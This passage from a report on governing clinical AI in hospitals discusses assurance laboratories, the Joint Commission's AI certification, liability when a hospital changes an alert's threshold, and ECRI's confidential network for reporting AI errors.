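If each of the 95 organisations with Epic's newer sepsis model spent 58 hours testing it, the total would be about 5,500 hours, much of it spent on the same definitions and code. In a 2024 *JAMA* article, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to avoid this duplication. A laboratory would test a developer's model on records from several health systems and report how well it worked for different kinds of patients, and hospitals could read the report before buying. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which some of the same people helped to found, then planned to certify such laboratories.

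Critics object that the organisations best equipped to run a laboratory are big academic centres and technology companies, which often build AI themselves or invest in firms that do, and so could be testing their competitors' products. Republican members of Congress raised this concern with the FDA in 2024. Fees and delays would also hurt small developers most, since a large vendor can spread the cost of a test over hundreds of customers. Both problems would shrink if hospitals or the government paid for the tests and no laboratory could test a product that competed with its owner's.

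A central laboratory would still test the model on other hospitals' patients, which is the weakness Youssef and colleagues saw in external validation. Small hospitals would benefit more from a laboratory that wrote the test once and helped each hospital run it on its own records than from one that only published a score.

Larger systems can also help their smaller neighbours. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham use a sepsis model that the whole group's records made possible, and the Health AI Partnership, which Duke helped to set up, advises health centres and community hospitals outside any such group. An independent hospital may hesitate to depend on a neighbour that competes for its patients or might want to buy it. The two would also need to agree on who may see patient records and who is responsible if the neighbour's test misses a fault.

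Vendors offer a third kind of help. In 2024 Epic released Seismometer, free software that lets a hospital compare a model's predictions with what happened to its patients, overall and by group. In that year's survey, 80% of hospitals with the leading vendor's record system tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other hospitals. The software probably explains little of the gap, because the survey began before it was widely available and the leading vendor's customers tend to be larger hospitals. A vendor that supplies the test for its own product also has a conflict of interest. Experts can inspect the calculation because the code is public, but the hospital still has to choose the definition of sepsis, and the results for Epic's first sepsis model varied widely with the definition used.

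### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission has tried to give hospitals of every size the same process for overseeing AI. In June 2025, it announced a partnership with CHAI that aimed to bring shared practices to more than 80% of US health care organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). The partners released their guidance on 17 September, according to AHA's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025), and the Joint Commission opened its voluntary certification in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare reports that any health care organisation can apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation.

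The certification covers five areas. These examples of what each involves come mostly from the guidance on which it builds:

- Governance: the hospital has written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, puts someone with technical expertise in charge and keeps its board informed.
- Data management: it encrypts patient data, controls who can see them and limits what vendors may do with them.
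- Risk and bias: it asks vendors about known limitations and finds out whether they tested the tool on patients like its own.
- Monitoring: it tests tools more often if they influence clinical decisions than if they help with paperwork.
- Transparency and training: it tells patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and trains staff on the tools they use.

The guidance makes allowances for hospitals with few staff. The Joint Commission and CHAI say a hospital can use its existing safety and quality committees, and a vendor or another outside company can do the monitoring. They advise deciding who will monitor a tool before signing the contract. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say they designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

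Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's biggest health network, was the first organisation to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification, which it announced on 29 July. Joel Klein, its chief digital officer, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract, the data the network had used to evaluate it and the risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff how they used the tool. "Do they follow it slavishly? Do they not even know it exists?" Klein said. An emergency nurse replied that the tool's output was one more data point, like a white blood cell count.

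This method, which the Joint Commission calls a tracer, should expose a hospital that has good written policies but does no testing. But it mainly checks procedures, and the guidance sets no minimum sensitivity or limit on false alarms. A hospital could document that its sepsis model misses two-thirds of cases, record a committee's decision to keep it and still satisfy much of the guidance. Leapfrog's test of drug alerts goes further because it scores what the software does when a prescriber enters a dangerous order. The Joint Commission could similarly have hospitals run a standard set of fictitious patients through their AI tools.

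Because the scheme is voluntary, the hospitals that most need help with testing may be the last to apply. The Joint Commission could add similar requirements to its ordinary accreditation, which many hospitals use to qualify for Medicare payments. That would reach far more hospitals, but some small ones might stop using their AI rather than pay to document it.

### Who may be liable

No US court appears to have decided who is liable when a hospital changes the threshold of an AI alert and a patient is harmed. Lawyers have to reason from older cases about hospitals, devices and ordinary software, and the law differs between states. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched more than 800 software-related injury cases for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found few that involved AI in patient care.

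In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital owes its patients a direct duty to maintain safe equipment and adopt adequate policies. If a hospital committee raised the score that triggers a sepsis alert from 25 to 40, and a patient who scored 32 died, the family could argue that the hospital breached this duty. They would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have chosen a lower threshold and that an alert would have led to treatment in time.

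The hospital's own tests could help either side. If a silent trial showed that nurses could not keep up with the alerts at a threshold of 25, that would support the committee's choice. A trial in which the new threshold missed most cases would be damaging if the committee had seen the result and done nothing. Keeping the vendor's default might not protect the hospital either, if it had reason to know that the default worked badly.

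The vendor might reply that the hospital altered its product. This defence is weak if the software is designed to let customers set the threshold, but stronger if the hospital retrained the model against the vendor's instructions. The contract may matter more, because some vendors require the hospital to cover the cost of claims. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms, but a 25-bed hospital has little bargaining power.

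US courts often let juries consider clinical guidelines as evidence of good care, but departing from one does not usually prove negligence. A hospital's own rules can also count as evidence. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois supreme court allowed a jury to consider the hospital's bylaws and national accreditation standards. A lawyer might use the Joint Commission's AI guidance the same way, although it is voluntary. A hospital that adapts a guideline and records its reasons is therefore probably safer than one that adopts the guideline unchanged and then ignores it.

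A doctor who gives the wrong drug because AI software recommended it can still be negligent if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the mistake. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and the patient may also sue it for choosing or maintaining the software badly. Claims against the manufacturer depend partly on how the FDA reviewed the product. Most AI devices were cleared based on similarity to an older device, which generally does not block such claims under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), approval through the FDA's fullest review blocks many of them.

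Doctors can also be blamed for rejecting a model's advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When AI had flagged the bleed, 73% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. Jurors were more lenient if they learned how often the AI's warnings were false. The jurors were online volunteers reading a short case, but the result gives doctors a reason to order tests they think unnecessary, because every override leaves a record. It also gives hospitals a reason to measure and record each alert's false-alarm rate.

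Under an anti-discrimination rule that took effect in May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. A hospital that never tests for bias would struggle to show that it had made those efforts.

European law is more explicit about modifications. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as if they had made it. A hospital that retrains a model on its own initiative could take on that liability, as well as the provider's duties under the AI Act.

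### Reporting AI errors

Hospitals must already report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but much decision-support software is not legally a device. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, has run a confidential network for reporting faulty medical technology since 1972, and added AI to it in 2026. Anyone in health care can report an AI error for free, including one that staff caught before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate the error and tell whoever reported it what they found. If they identify a wider danger, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

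ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or legal compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and selective to show how common such errors are, but the share who were unsure matters, because people can't report a mistake they don't recognise.

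Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate. Twenty reports about one sepsis model may mean that it is dangerous, that hundreds of hospitals use it or that its users are unusually conscientious. The reports are more useful for finding patterns, such as a model that fails after the same software update in four hospitals. For investigators to see these patterns, reports need to include the model's version, the threshold or prompt in use and any local changes. Without these details, investigators can't tell a fault in the product from a fault in one hospital's settings.

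Fear of lawsuits may keep hospitals from reporting AI errors. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that hospitals remove identifying details from their reports and send them to an independent body, such as a Patient Safety Organization. A 2005 federal law generally keeps information that hospitals prepare for these organizations out of court. ECRI runs one, but that organization is separate from the network that now accepts reports of AI errors, so a hospital should find out which protections apply before it sends a report. If staff at one hospital notice a fault in a sepsis model and report it, a 25-bed hospital that has never tested the same model could learn of the fault from an ECRI hazard report.
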